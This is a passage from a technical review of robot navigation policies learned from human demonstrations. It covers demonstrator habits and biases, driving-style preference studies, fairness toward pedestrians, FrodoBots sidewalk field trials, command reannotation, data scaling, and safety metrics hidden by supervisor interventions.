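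These differences concern people, and the claim that trained robots pick them up has so far been argued rather than tested. Karnan and colleagues warned of regional habits in SCAND, but nobody seems to have trained policies on drivers from two countries and tested both policies in each country. It is easier to see how a few people's habits can determine a robot's manners. Kathuria and colleagues used demonstrations from only seven combinations of starting points and goals to teach their simulated robot to let a person through a doorway first. If the demonstrators had pushed ahead, the robot would presumably have learned to do that.

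### Drivers who want more caution than they show

The best evidence on appetite for risk comes from research on driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognize their own driving.

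They then scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test rides. They usually preferred the style they believed was their own, and the scores of these two styles had a correlation of 0.86. But they were poor at recognizing their own driving. The scores of their believed and actual styles had a correlation of only 0.40, and between 46% and 67% of the students misidentified their own style on each ride. One student, while riding in a copy of their own driving, remarked that the car left more room than they would have.

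The sample was small and young, and the statistical test appears to treat about 60 comparisons from 15 people as independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four rides. On one of the other two, where a slow car forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a slightly less defensive style than their own.

Later work supports this. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that some drivers prefer a style like their own, but most preferred a passive style that adapts the car's position in the lane to oncoming traffic. These drivers also misjudged their own style. *MAVERIC* (2023), which presents a method for personalizing autonomous cars, cites an experiment in which people trusted defensive driving more. The method therefore adjusts the car's style relative to the user's own instead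 of just copying it.

Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations show how people drive, which may differ from how they want a car to drive them. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. A pedestrian has no control over a delivery robot either, so an operator may well demonstrate passes that they would find too close on foot. This also means that a company can't screen operators by asking them how carefully they drive.

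There is some direct evidence that robots inherit their demonstrators' pace. In the DexDICE experiment, the policy trained only on cautious runs was by far the slowest, although the training methods differed too.

### Unequal treatment of pedestrians

People don't make way for everyone equally. In *Asymmetries in Group-Individual Collision Avoidance due to Social Factors*, Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2024) measured how much each side does to avoid a collision when a pair of pedestrians meets someone walking alone. In a later study, Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2025) found that how far pairs deviate from their path depends on how closely the two people are interacting. The difference was greatest when the lone pedestrian was on a near-collision course. A policy that copies pedestrians could pick up these asymmetries, and more harmful ones related to age, race or disability.

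*From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how demonstrators could pass on biases to a robot. Demonstrators can treat some people worse than others, and the robot copies them. The recordings can also leave some people out. If they include nobody with a mobility impairment, the robot may mispredict the path of someone who walks slowly and get in their way. A network can also learn to rely on a characteristic such as gender because it predicts what the demonstrators did. Testing may not reveal these problems. Hurtado and colleagues describe a navigation system for assistive robots whose developers tested it in a corridor without any women, citing research on gender differences in spatial problem solving.

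Their main example is a robot that estimates how much personal space each pedestrian wants from the person's gender, distance and relationship to the robot. Its rules never allow it into the nearer zone around a woman. The robot learns from people's reactions, but it adjusts only the part of its model that deals with relationships, so feedback from women could not change how far it stays from them. As a guide in a shopping mall, it might lose contact with the women it is guiding. Hurtado and colleagues use this example to show that robots can learn bias from demonstrations, but the robot's designers wrote this rule themselves.

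Their proposed remedy, relearning, would start after the robot enters service:

1. The robot keeps a log of its encounters, including its speed, its distance from people and any collisions.
2. An algorithm sorts the encounters into clusters of similar behavior.
3. For each cluster k and each protected characteristic n, such as age or race, the system estimates the strength of the relationship between them, Dₖₙ. If Dₖₙ exceeds a threshold uₙ, the system raises an alarm.
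4. The robot trains again by reinforcement learning, with a lower reward for the behavior that caused the alarm.

Hurtado and colleagues write that this system can effectively reduce bias, but they did not build or test it. They acknowledge that demographic information is rarely available. A robot that guessed every passerby's race instead would create a privacy problem. A person would also have to review the alarms, because some differences in how a robot treats people are justified. Hurtado and colleagues accept, for example, that a robot may drive more slowly near older people.

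In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), three OpenAI models that process images and text chose a robot's route to one of several human-resources employees. Across 100 runs, the models consistently sent the robot to the same woman. The researchers suspect that the models judged her more experienced because of her age, gender and cultural background. However, the experiment measured workload rather than safety, and the models had not learned to navigate from human drivers.

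*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites audits in which software for detecting people missed children, women and darker-skinned people more often than others. A robot using this software could brake too late for a child even if its demonstrators had treated everyone alike.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a navigation policy trained on demonstrations keeps different distances from different groups of people, or yields to them differently. Such a test would be feasible. If passing distances have a standard deviation of 30 cm, detecting a 10 cm difference between two groups takes about 140 independent passes per group at the usual significance level and power. The robot's sensors limit which groups a policy can treat differently. A policy that relies on a flat laser scan can react to the outline of a wheelchair but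 not to skin color, while a policy with a camera could react to both.

### The effect of the controls and of being recorded

An operator may drive a robot differently from how they would walk or drive a car. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, participants rated how closely the simulator matched their daily driving on a scale from −3 to +3, and the most common answer was +1. Several struggled with the steering or the brakes, and those with a year of driving experience or less could not use the simulator properly. In a pilot test, one person recognized their own driving because the car stopped too early at an intersection. They blamed the early stop on a tight brake.

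If the same brake makes every driver stop early, the dataset contains a bias that recruiting more drivers would not remove, even though each early stop might look like a random mistake. Basu and colleagues adjusted the brake and the steering before the main study. A robotics team could check for effects of the controls by having a few operators repeat the same route with a second controller.

An operator who knows that a recording will train a robot may drive more politely than usual. This could make the robot safer, unless the operator relaxes after a few hours and most of the data are recorded after that. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in robot operators or in policies trained on their driving.

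### Recruiting more varied demonstrators

One way to address a habit that demonstrators share is to recruit people who don't have it. Hurtado and colleagues call for more diverse data and for underrepresented groups to take part in development. Varied demonstrators widen the range of norms in the data but lower action consistency, because people with different norms act differently in the same situation.

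Suppose half the demonstrators come from a place where people pass each other at 0.5 m, and the other half from a place where they keep 1.2 m. As with left and right turns around an obstacle, a policy trained to minimize squared error learns the average, 0.85 m, which neither group uses when driving. The average also depends on who signs up. If 80% of the demonstrators pass at 0.5 m, the policy learns to pass at 0.64 m. A policy trained to minimize absolute error instead learns the median, which is 0.5 m in this case, so the smaller group has no influence on the distance.

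A policy that can represent several options would pass people at 0.5 m half the time and at 1.2 m the other half. Each pass would follow a real norm, but bystanders could not tell which to expect. Someone who has watched the robot many times and expects the average distance, 0.85 m, would be wrong by 0.35 m every time.

| Policy | Meeting someone used to 0.5 m | Meeting someone used to 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
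| Averages the demonstrations | 35 cm further away than expected | 35 cm closer than expected |
| Picks one norm at random | 70 cm further away, half the time | 70 cm closer, half the time |
| Knows the local norm | As expected | As expected |

Passing too close is likely to be worse than leaving too much room, which is a reason for a company to always choose 1.2 m. But at that distance, a robot 60 cm wide needs a corridor 2.3 m wide to pass a person 50 cm wide. In a narrower corridor, it would have to stop for everyone it met.

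It would be better to label each recording with the place or norm it came from and give the policy that label as an input. Demonstrations with the same label are then consistent, and the robot can use the label that fits its location. Without labels, recruiting demonstrators from the place where the robot will work is probably safer than mixing people from everywhere. No experiment seems to have compared navigation policies trained on uniform and varied groups of demonstrators, so the case for diversity is based on reasoning like this rather than direct evidence.

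### Settings, rules and ratings

Engineers can also make the norm an explicit setting. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy with four settings, each from −1 to +1: how much distance to keep, which side to pass on, how readily to yield, and how carefully to avoid splitting up groups. A planning program supplied the demonstrations by choosing paths that scored low on hand-written social costs. Each demonstration varied only one setting.

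At each refinement step, the policy estimates the noise left in its path as

ε̂ = ε_scene + Σᵢ wᵢ(ε_scene,i − ε_scene)

where ε_scene is the estimate from the robot's surroundings alone, and ε_scene,i is the estimate when the network also knows setting i. (This is the formula for the weights that the researchers used in their experiments.) Each setting therefore adds the change that it makes on its own, multiplied by a weight wᵢ. The weights of all active settings add up to 5.

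Schaible and colleagues tested the settings in 500 simulated encounters each. In the table, a passing side of +1 means that the robot always keeps right and −1 that it always keeps left:

| Setting | Average distance to nearest person | Passing side | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.38 m | +0.07 | 4% |
| Least distance | 2.27 m | −0.15 | 0% |
| Most distance | 3.28 m | +0.23 | 5% |
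| Pass on the right | 2.59 m | +0.76 | 0% |
| Pass on the left | 2.55 m | −0.71 | 0% |
| All four at +1 | 2.87 m | +0.41 | 0% |

None of the settings led to a collision, and one policy could follow either passing convention without new training. Asking for more distance had the side effect of making the robot favor the right. The robot kept right less consistently when all four settings were active, possibly because each then had only a quarter of the total weight.

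The policy also copied the planner's habits unevenly. When both had to pass on the left, the planner scored −0.57 and the policy −0.71, so training and guidance had exaggerated the habit. At the highest setting for respecting groups, the planner spent 1% of its time between people walking together and the policy spent 7.5%, though the planner timed out in 26% of runs. The simulated pedestrians never reacted to the robot, and the paper gives no collision rates for the tests with a real robot.

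Whoever writes a robot's settings and rules chooses the norm it follows. Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024), in *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, interviewed experts from industry and universities. Avoiding collisions was the only measure that all of them considered important. A developer who writes rules about politeness therefore can't rely on a professional consensus.

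*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) trained simulated robots with a penalty for coming within a "discomfort distance" of people. The robots often collided when this distance was zero and often ran out of time when it was above 0.1 m. A distance of 0.1 m worked well only when the pedestrians were fairly predictable. The best results came from a distance that grew with each pedestrian's unpredictability. But this might also keep robots further away from children or people with an uneven gait, and someone would have to decide whether that is fair.

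Preference ratings let more people help decide how a robot should behave. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues had online participants rank videos of a robot passing people in different ways. But raters have habits too, and ten thousand ratings from four people mostly reflect those four people's tastes. Raters can also overlook differences in behavior. In the 2024 study of lane position, 47% of participants clearly perceived differences between the driving styles, while 50% perceived them only partly. Camera angle may matter as well, and *Point of View* (2026) examines how the viewer's perspective affects ratings of a robot's sociability.

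Whether a rule is considerate can also depend on who is walking past. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about robot encounters as 600 invented people, then converted the answers into walking speeds, preferred distances and other properties of simulated pedestrians. They tested three hand-written navigation programs. One avoids people at the last moment, one pulls aside early and waits, and one relies on people to do part of the avoiding.

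The researchers then gave 202 of the invented people a deadline and changed nothing else about them. In 22.4% of comparisons between two programs, this reversed which one delayed pedestrians less. It reversed which robot had the shorter travel time in only 8.6%. Deadlines increased the average delay caused by the program that pulls aside but reduced it for the other two.

The 22.4% figure probably overstates the practical effect, because Tan and colleagues counted any difference in average delay above 0.02 seconds. The pedestrians were also synthetic, and none of the programs had learned from demonstrations. Even so, a robot that copies a polite operator's habit of pulling aside may not be the most considerate robot in a station at rush hour. Over the whole experiment, the program that pulled aside hit pedestrians in 5.4% of runs, about twice as often as either of the other two programs.

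## Field trials on campuses and sidewalks

Because simulated pedestrians only do what their programmers expect, a few research groups have tested policies trained on human driving among real people, sometimes in places that were new to the robots. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which ran over 125 km of sidewalks and paths in four countries.

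### Sidewalk robots driven by online players

FrodoBots AI runs an online game in which members of the public steer small, cheap robots through real streets. Suomela and colleagues started with about 8,000 hours of recordings from this game, and they describe the players as non-experts.

The researchers removed drives, or parts of drives, in which the robot stood still or any sensor reading was missing. They combined GPS, compass and wheel-speed readings to better estimate the robot's position. The recordings don't show where a player was trying to go, so the researchers cut each drive roughly where the route began to double back, which gave them stretches that could plausibly lead to a goal. This cleaning left 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries.

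As described, none of these rules filters data by how safely the player drove. They would keep a segment in which a player clips a parked bicycle and carries on, but remove the ten seconds a player spends waiting for someone in a wheelchair, because the robot was stationary. Suomela and colleagues don't say how long a robot had to stand still before they removed the segment. Their best policies sometimes stopped for people, so the cleaned data probably still contained short waits, or at least the braking before them.

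The policy receives one camera image and the distance and direction to the goal, and predicts one second of driving commands. In the tests, the researchers ran it on a desktop computer that controlled the robots over the internet, with a delay of up to a second when the connection was good. At the average trial speed of about 0.44 m/s, a robot travels up to about 44 cm during that delay.

The four test routes were in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. Each was 250 to 400 m long and consisted of shorter segments, 30 in all. Every policy drove every route three times. The researchers trained one policy on 3,600 hours from 153 locations, all at least 95 km from the test sites. This is the "zero-shot" policy, which means that it had no training data from the places where it drove. They compared it with policies that also, or only, learned from 25 hours of driving at the test location:

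| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Time per 100 m | Distance to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other locations only (zero-shot) | 0.86 | 226 s | 64 m |
| Other locations and the test location | 0.67 | 220 s | 123 m |
| The test location only | 1.86 | 210 s | 39 m |

The zero-shot policy needed a person's help about once every 116 m, while the policies trained only on local driving needed it about once every 54 m. This is surprising because the local recordings at three of the four sites included the test route itself. The local policies had mostly memorized that route and tended to repeat it regardless of the goal. Unlike the large-scale policies, they didn't learn to avoid obstacles or stop for pedestrians. The one in Botswana only drove straight ahead, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and this accounts for part of the local policies' poor average.

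Adding local data to the large dataset seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Each policy drove 3 to 5 km in total. Over 4 km, the two rates amount to about 34 and 27 interventions. If interventions are independent, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much more than 40% of the time.

The intervention rate also covers much more than safety. The zero-shot policy failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking the wrong turn at an intersection or failing to turn around when the goal was behind it. An intervention to correct a wrong turn adds as much to the 0.86 as one that keeps the robot from hitting a child.

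### More places or more hours

To find out what kind of additional data helps, Suomela and colleagues trained 21 policies on different parts of the dataset, varying the number of locations separately from the number of hours per location. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and two hours per location seemed to be enough. More locations helped even when the total stayed at 128 hours.

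The failure rate roughly followed a power law,

Y = β · X^(−0.229)

where X is the number of training locations, Y is the share of segments that the robot fails, and β is a constant. Doubling X multiplies Y by 2^(−0.229), which is about 0.85, so each doubling removes about 15% of the failures. To halve them, one needs k doublings such that 0.85^k = 0.5. This gives k ≈ 4.3, or about 19 times as many locations. (The unrounded exponent gives about 21 times.) Starting from 153 locations, that means about 2,900. Removing 90% of the failures would take about 14 doublings, or 18,000 times as many locations, and there may not be that many different places to record.

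These figures assume that the trend continues. It showed no sign of leveling off at 64 locations, but nobody has tested it at 3,000. The trend also covers all failures, most of which did not involve collisions. As the number of locations grows, collisions could fall faster than wrong turns, or hardly at all.

Müller and colleagues could not tell from the OpenBot-Fleet trials whether images from more homes helped because they were more varied or because there were more of them. Suomela and colleagues separated the two effects and found that variety mattered far more. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, also found little benefit in quantity. Tripling their training set from 250,000 to 750,000 samples raised the success rate by only 2%.

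A new location also brings a different robot, possibly with a faulty compass, and perhaps different players, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about choosing demonstrators. Policies trained on one set of eight locations kept spinning in circles on the Kenyan route, and the problem disappeared when the researchers added more locations. They suspect that data quality varied between locations but did not find out what was wrong with those eight. Poor driving and poor sensors are both possible causes.

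### Why a simple model did best on noisy driving

Suomela and colleagues also compared network designs, each trained on 1,024 hours from 32 locations. The simplest, which uses regression to predict a single sequence of commands from the latest image, had the highest average success rate, slightly above a diffusion policy and two related designs that can represent several options. This seems odd, because regression averages left and right turns into a collision with the obstacle between them.

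The researchers' explanation is that a model flexible enough to represent several good options also represents the noise. Regression averages out most of the players' jitter, while a model that samples from their full range of behavior reproduces it. Averaging helps more than it hurts when the data contain more noise than real disagreement about which way to go.

The averaging problem did appear, but in another form. With ordinary squared error, the regression policy drove straight ahead unless it was about to hit something, because most of the recordings show a robot driving straight. The researchers therefore multiplied the loss for each sample by

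1 + 9·|ω|

where |ω| is the sharpest turn in the sample, on a scale from 0 to 1. A full turn counts ten times as much as driving straight. This made the robot follow its goal better, but it may have a cost for safety. A player who swerves around a pedestrian can count up to ten times, while one who brakes in a straight line and lets the pedestrian pass counts only once.

The comparison calls for caution because the differences in average success were small and the ranking changed from place to place. The models that represent several options also trained without the extra weight on turns, so the conditions were not entirely equal. Another regression model, which used the last six images, also did worse than the simple one. It seemed to rely too much on the similarity of successive images and reacted less to obstacles, and the uneven delays of remote control may have hurt it further. Noise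 in the demonstrations is therefore only part of the explanation.

Han and colleagues got a similarly surprising result with their campus recordings. Mirroring had given the data a matching right turn for every left turn, yet a network that predicted one average sequence of commands still succeeded in 93.5% of 108 simulated runs, compared with 98.1% for the network that handled left, straight and right separately. This is probably because a robot is seldom exactly in the middle, where the two turns cancel out.

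### Replacing the players' commands

Another response to poor driving is to keep the recordings but discard the steering commands. In *Learning to Drive Anywhere with Model-Based Reannotation*, Hirose, Ignatova and colleagues (2025) used an earlier release of the FrodoBots data, with 2,000 hours of driving from more than ten cities. They report that policies trained on the raw commands performed poorly. The players varied in skill, and the robots' sensors were too unreliable to establish exactly where a robot had been. The researchers kept 700 hours with improved position estimates.

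Their method has two stages. First, they train a network to work out how to get from one recorded image to another that the robot reached shortly afterwards, usually about 3 m away. This network doesn't copy the player. It proposes a sequence of commands, a simple model of a wheeled robot predicts where they would lead, and training adjusts the network to minimize

J = Σᵢ [(p_goal − pᵢ)² + cᵢ² + (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)²]

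Here pᵢ is the robot's predicted position and heading at step i, p_goal is where the player's robot ended up, cᵢ estimates whether the robot would be in collision (0 means no collision), and aᵢ is the command. The three terms reward reaching the goal, staying clear of obstacles and driving smoothly.

In the second stage, this network generates a new command for every moment of the recordings. A second policy, called LogoNav, learns from the new commands by ordinary behavior cloning, with goals around 50 m away. In tests in six cities on three continents, it drove more than 300 m through places that were not in its training data, some with pedestrians.

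Reannotation should remove the effects of a shaky thumb, late corrections and pointless zigzags. It is less likely to remove a bad decision about where to go, because p_goal comes from the player. If a player drove to within 20 cm of someone at a bus stop, the computed commands lead smoothly to the same place. The formula doesn't measure how close the robot feels to that person, and the collision term applies only if the network recognizes that the robot would hit her. The engineers who write such a formula also become demonstrators of a kind, since the final policy copies their idea of good driving.

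Suomela and colleagues trained usable policies on the players' own commands after cleaning them, so the two groups disagree about whether replacing the commands is necessary. Their robots, routes and definitions of success differ too much for a direct comparison. The only outside test of the reannotated policy was in simulation, where He and colleagues ran it in 26 scenes reconstructed from real places. With pedestrians present but no added obstacles, the policy reached the goal in 71% of runs but collided 1.01 times per run on average. Under the benchmark's rules, a run can include up to two collisions, whether with a trash can or a person, and still count as a success.

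### Justifying the players' paths

A newer project also uses the players' recordings but leaves their driving as it was. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation*, wanted a robot that follows spoken-style instructions such as "navigate to the red car." The recordings contain no instructions, so they had a model that processes images and text invent them:

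1. A teacher copy of the model sees a camera image with the path that the robot went on to take drawn over it. It writes down a likely goal, a description of the scene and a reason for the path.
2. A student copy sees the plain image and the goal. It learns to produce the same description and reason, and to predict the path.
3. After every few steps of training, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's, so the two improve together.

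The path loss compares the student's prediction with the recorded path, so this is still behavior cloning and does nothing to correct bad driving. It may even teach the student to justify bad driving. For the FrodoBots recordings, the teacher's instructions state that a human operator chose the path, then add, "Justify why this action is sensible." A capable model can justify almost any path. If the player cut between a parent and a child, the student would learn both the path and a justification for it.

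Feng and colleagues tested the policy on 13 tasks with ten trials each. It succeeded in 84% of the indoor trials, compared with 54% for the best competing method. Outdoors, the figures were 95% and 90%, a difference of two trials out of 40. A person inspected every planned path before the robot executed it and could make it replan up to three times. The success rates therefore reflect both the policy and the human checks, and the researchers don't report how many dangerous plans the person rejected.

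In one comparison relevant to data quality, the full method succeeded in 80% of trials on five of the tasks. When the researchers trained the robot on the same recorded driving with the invented goals but without the reasons, success fell to 26%.

### The same recordings with better training

*Ratatouille*, the campus project of Han and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that training matters as much as data. They trained two policies on the same recordings, one by plain behavior cloning and the other with several changes to the network and the training.

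Their two headline figures come from different tests. In simulation, the success rate more than tripled, from 28% to 98%. In 24 real runs per policy, among four to six people, it doubled:

| Driver | Success rate | Collisions per meter | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 38% | 0.06 | 23.3 s |
| *Ratatouille* | 79% | 0.01 | 28.2 s |
| Behavior cloning with SCAND's way of representing the scene | 25% | 0.08 | 37.5 s |

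Real collisions therefore fell sixfold. That figure may understate the improvement, because the collisions also became milder. *Ratatouille* tended to clip someone while turning, whereas the other two policies frequently drove into people head-on. After a head-on collision, the researchers had to pause the run and wait for the person to move, which is also why plain behavior cloning has the shortest time. The last row is a reason to be cautious about small, calm trials, because participants who met a policy of this kind one at a time in the SCAND study had rated it as very safe.

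One of the most effective changes was to disturb the network during training. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers went back to the best version so far and moved all its weights 30% of the way toward those of a random network. They suspect this keeps the network able to learn as it alternates between two tasks, following a path and avoiding people. They also compressed the information about the path into 16 numbers but used 128 for the people nearby, to discourage the network from ignoring pedestrians. A training algorithm that shrinks the weights in a separate step also made a large difference, as did mirroring.

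The claim that the data stayed the same is true only of the recordings, because mirroring doubled the number of training examples by adding a flipped copy of each. Han and colleagues also tested in simulation how the policies performed when the recordings contained no clockwise loops. Plain behavior cloning became much worse, while *Ratatouille* did about as well as before, because mirroring supplied the missing direction.

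This is a problem for any study that attributes an improvement to better demonstrations. Even the result of a fair comparison, with one network and two sets of recordings, holds only for that network. In the robot-arm experiments, the gap between experienced and inexperienced operators was also smaller with a recurrent network than with a plain one. A study of demonstrators would be more convincing if it repeated the comparison with at least two training procedures, one of them as good as the researchers can make it.

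However, *Ratatouille* doesn't show that the quality of demonstrations is unimportant. One person did all the driving, so we can't tell how well the same training would work with a careless operator's demonstrations. One collision per 100 m is still far too many for a hospital, and the robot also occasionally clipped people in a public food court. The advantage of better training may also shrink as the amount of data grows. In simulation, where a program supplied the demonstrations, plain behavior cloning succeeded more often than *Ratatouille* once both policies were trained on 500,000 recorded moments, although *Ratatouille* still earned more reward.

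He and colleagues also improved a policy without new recordings, by letting it practice in simulation with penalties for collisions. On a real wheeled robot, success rose from 32% to 51% and collisions fell from 0.78 to 0.60 per run. On a four-legged robot, collisions fell from 0.91 to 0.62 per run. Some of these courses had obstacles, but none had pedestrians. *SPAN-Nav* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate which parts of the space around the robot are occupied, and reports collision costs in a simulated city at less than a quarter of their previous level. The researchers trained partly on FrodoBots recordings but added millions of other examples, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

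### One method, two sources of data

He and colleagues also made the opposite comparison, although they were not studying demonstrators. CityWalker is a navigation method that its developers trained on 2,000 hours of web videos. He and colleagues retrained it on their own 100 hours of recordings from robots and other platforms, then tested both versions in the reconstructed scenes:

| Scene | Success, web videos | Success, new recordings | Collisions per run, web videos | Collisions per run, new recordings |
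|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66% | 67% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Obstacles | 43% | 52% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrians | 56% | 63% | 1.04 | 2.34 |
| Obstacles and pedestrians | 37% | 47% | 2.25 | 2.52 |

The smaller dataset raised the success rate in every kind of scene, but it more than doubled the number of collisions in scenes with pedestrians and no added obstacles. The robots completed 66% of the route in both cases, so the extra collisions were not simply a result of driving further. A team that looked only at the success rate would conclude that the smaller dataset was better and deploy a more dangerous robot.

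People in web videos may be better teachers of how to behave around pedestrians than people with joysticks, but the web dataset was also 20 times larger, and He and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. The collisions happened in simulation, in only 26 scenes. Still, unlike the invented example of the smoothness filter, the result shows that success and safety can move in opposite directions when the data change and the method stays the same.

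### What supervisors hide

In all of these trials, someone was ready to step in, or did so before the robot even moved. This is the right way to run them, but it means that nobody knows what the robot would have done next. The rules for counting also leave out some of the moments that matter most:

| Trial | What people did during the tests | What the main figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Suomela and colleagues | Took over to prevent harm | Collisions from which the robot freed itself, harassment, and takeovers to yield to vehicles |
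| Feng and colleagues | Checked each planned path | Dangerous plans that the checker rejected in time |
| Han and colleagues | Paused after a collision until the person had moved | How hard the robot hit someone |
| He and colleagues, real robots | Stood by to stop the robot | Anything involving pedestrians |

The first row understandably excludes vehicles, because we learn little about the policy if a supervisor stops the robot at the curb whenever a car approaches. But as a result, a policy that would have driven under the car gets the same score as one that would have waited.

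Serious injuries are too rare for trials of this size to measure. If nobody had been injured during a policy's 4 km on the four routes, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries in 4 km, by the 3/n rule. Even with no injuries over all 125 km, the true rate could be as high as one every 42 km, and a delivery company would need a rate thousands of times lower. The 125 km also combines more than 20 policies, some of them deliberately trained on very little data.

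None of the trials deliberately compared careful with careless demonstrators. The FrodoBots recordings would allow such an experiment, because at each location different players drove roughly the same route on different days. Raters could sort the players by how they behaved around pedestrians. Engineers could then train one policy on the careful players and another on the careless ones, with the same locations, hours and network. If training on the careful players halved the intervention rate from 0.86 to 0.43 per 100 m, about 5.5 km of driving per policy would usually be enough to detect the difference. The total of 11 km is less than a tenth of what Suomela and colleagues drove. A test that counted only interventions that prevent harm would need more driving, about 16 km per policy if they made up a third of all interventions.

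### Accident records of delivery robots

Commercial fleets can drive much farther than researchers' robots, so their accident records could include harms that never occur in a 4 km trial. To help show how demonstrators affect safety, a record would have to state whether a policy or a remote operator was steering, which version of the policy was running, and whose driving it had learned from. It is unclear whether any public record contains all of this, and such records were not used to evaluate demonstrators in any of the sidewalk and campus trials above.

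Without those details, even a complete list of accidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian at a blind corner. Its policy may have copied an operator who took corners too fast, or it may never have seen a blind corner in training. Or the policy may have correctly decided to brake, but a slow connection delayed the braking by half a second. These causes need different remedies, and choosing better demonstrators would address only the first. An investigator with access to the recordings could look for similar corners and check how the operators took them.
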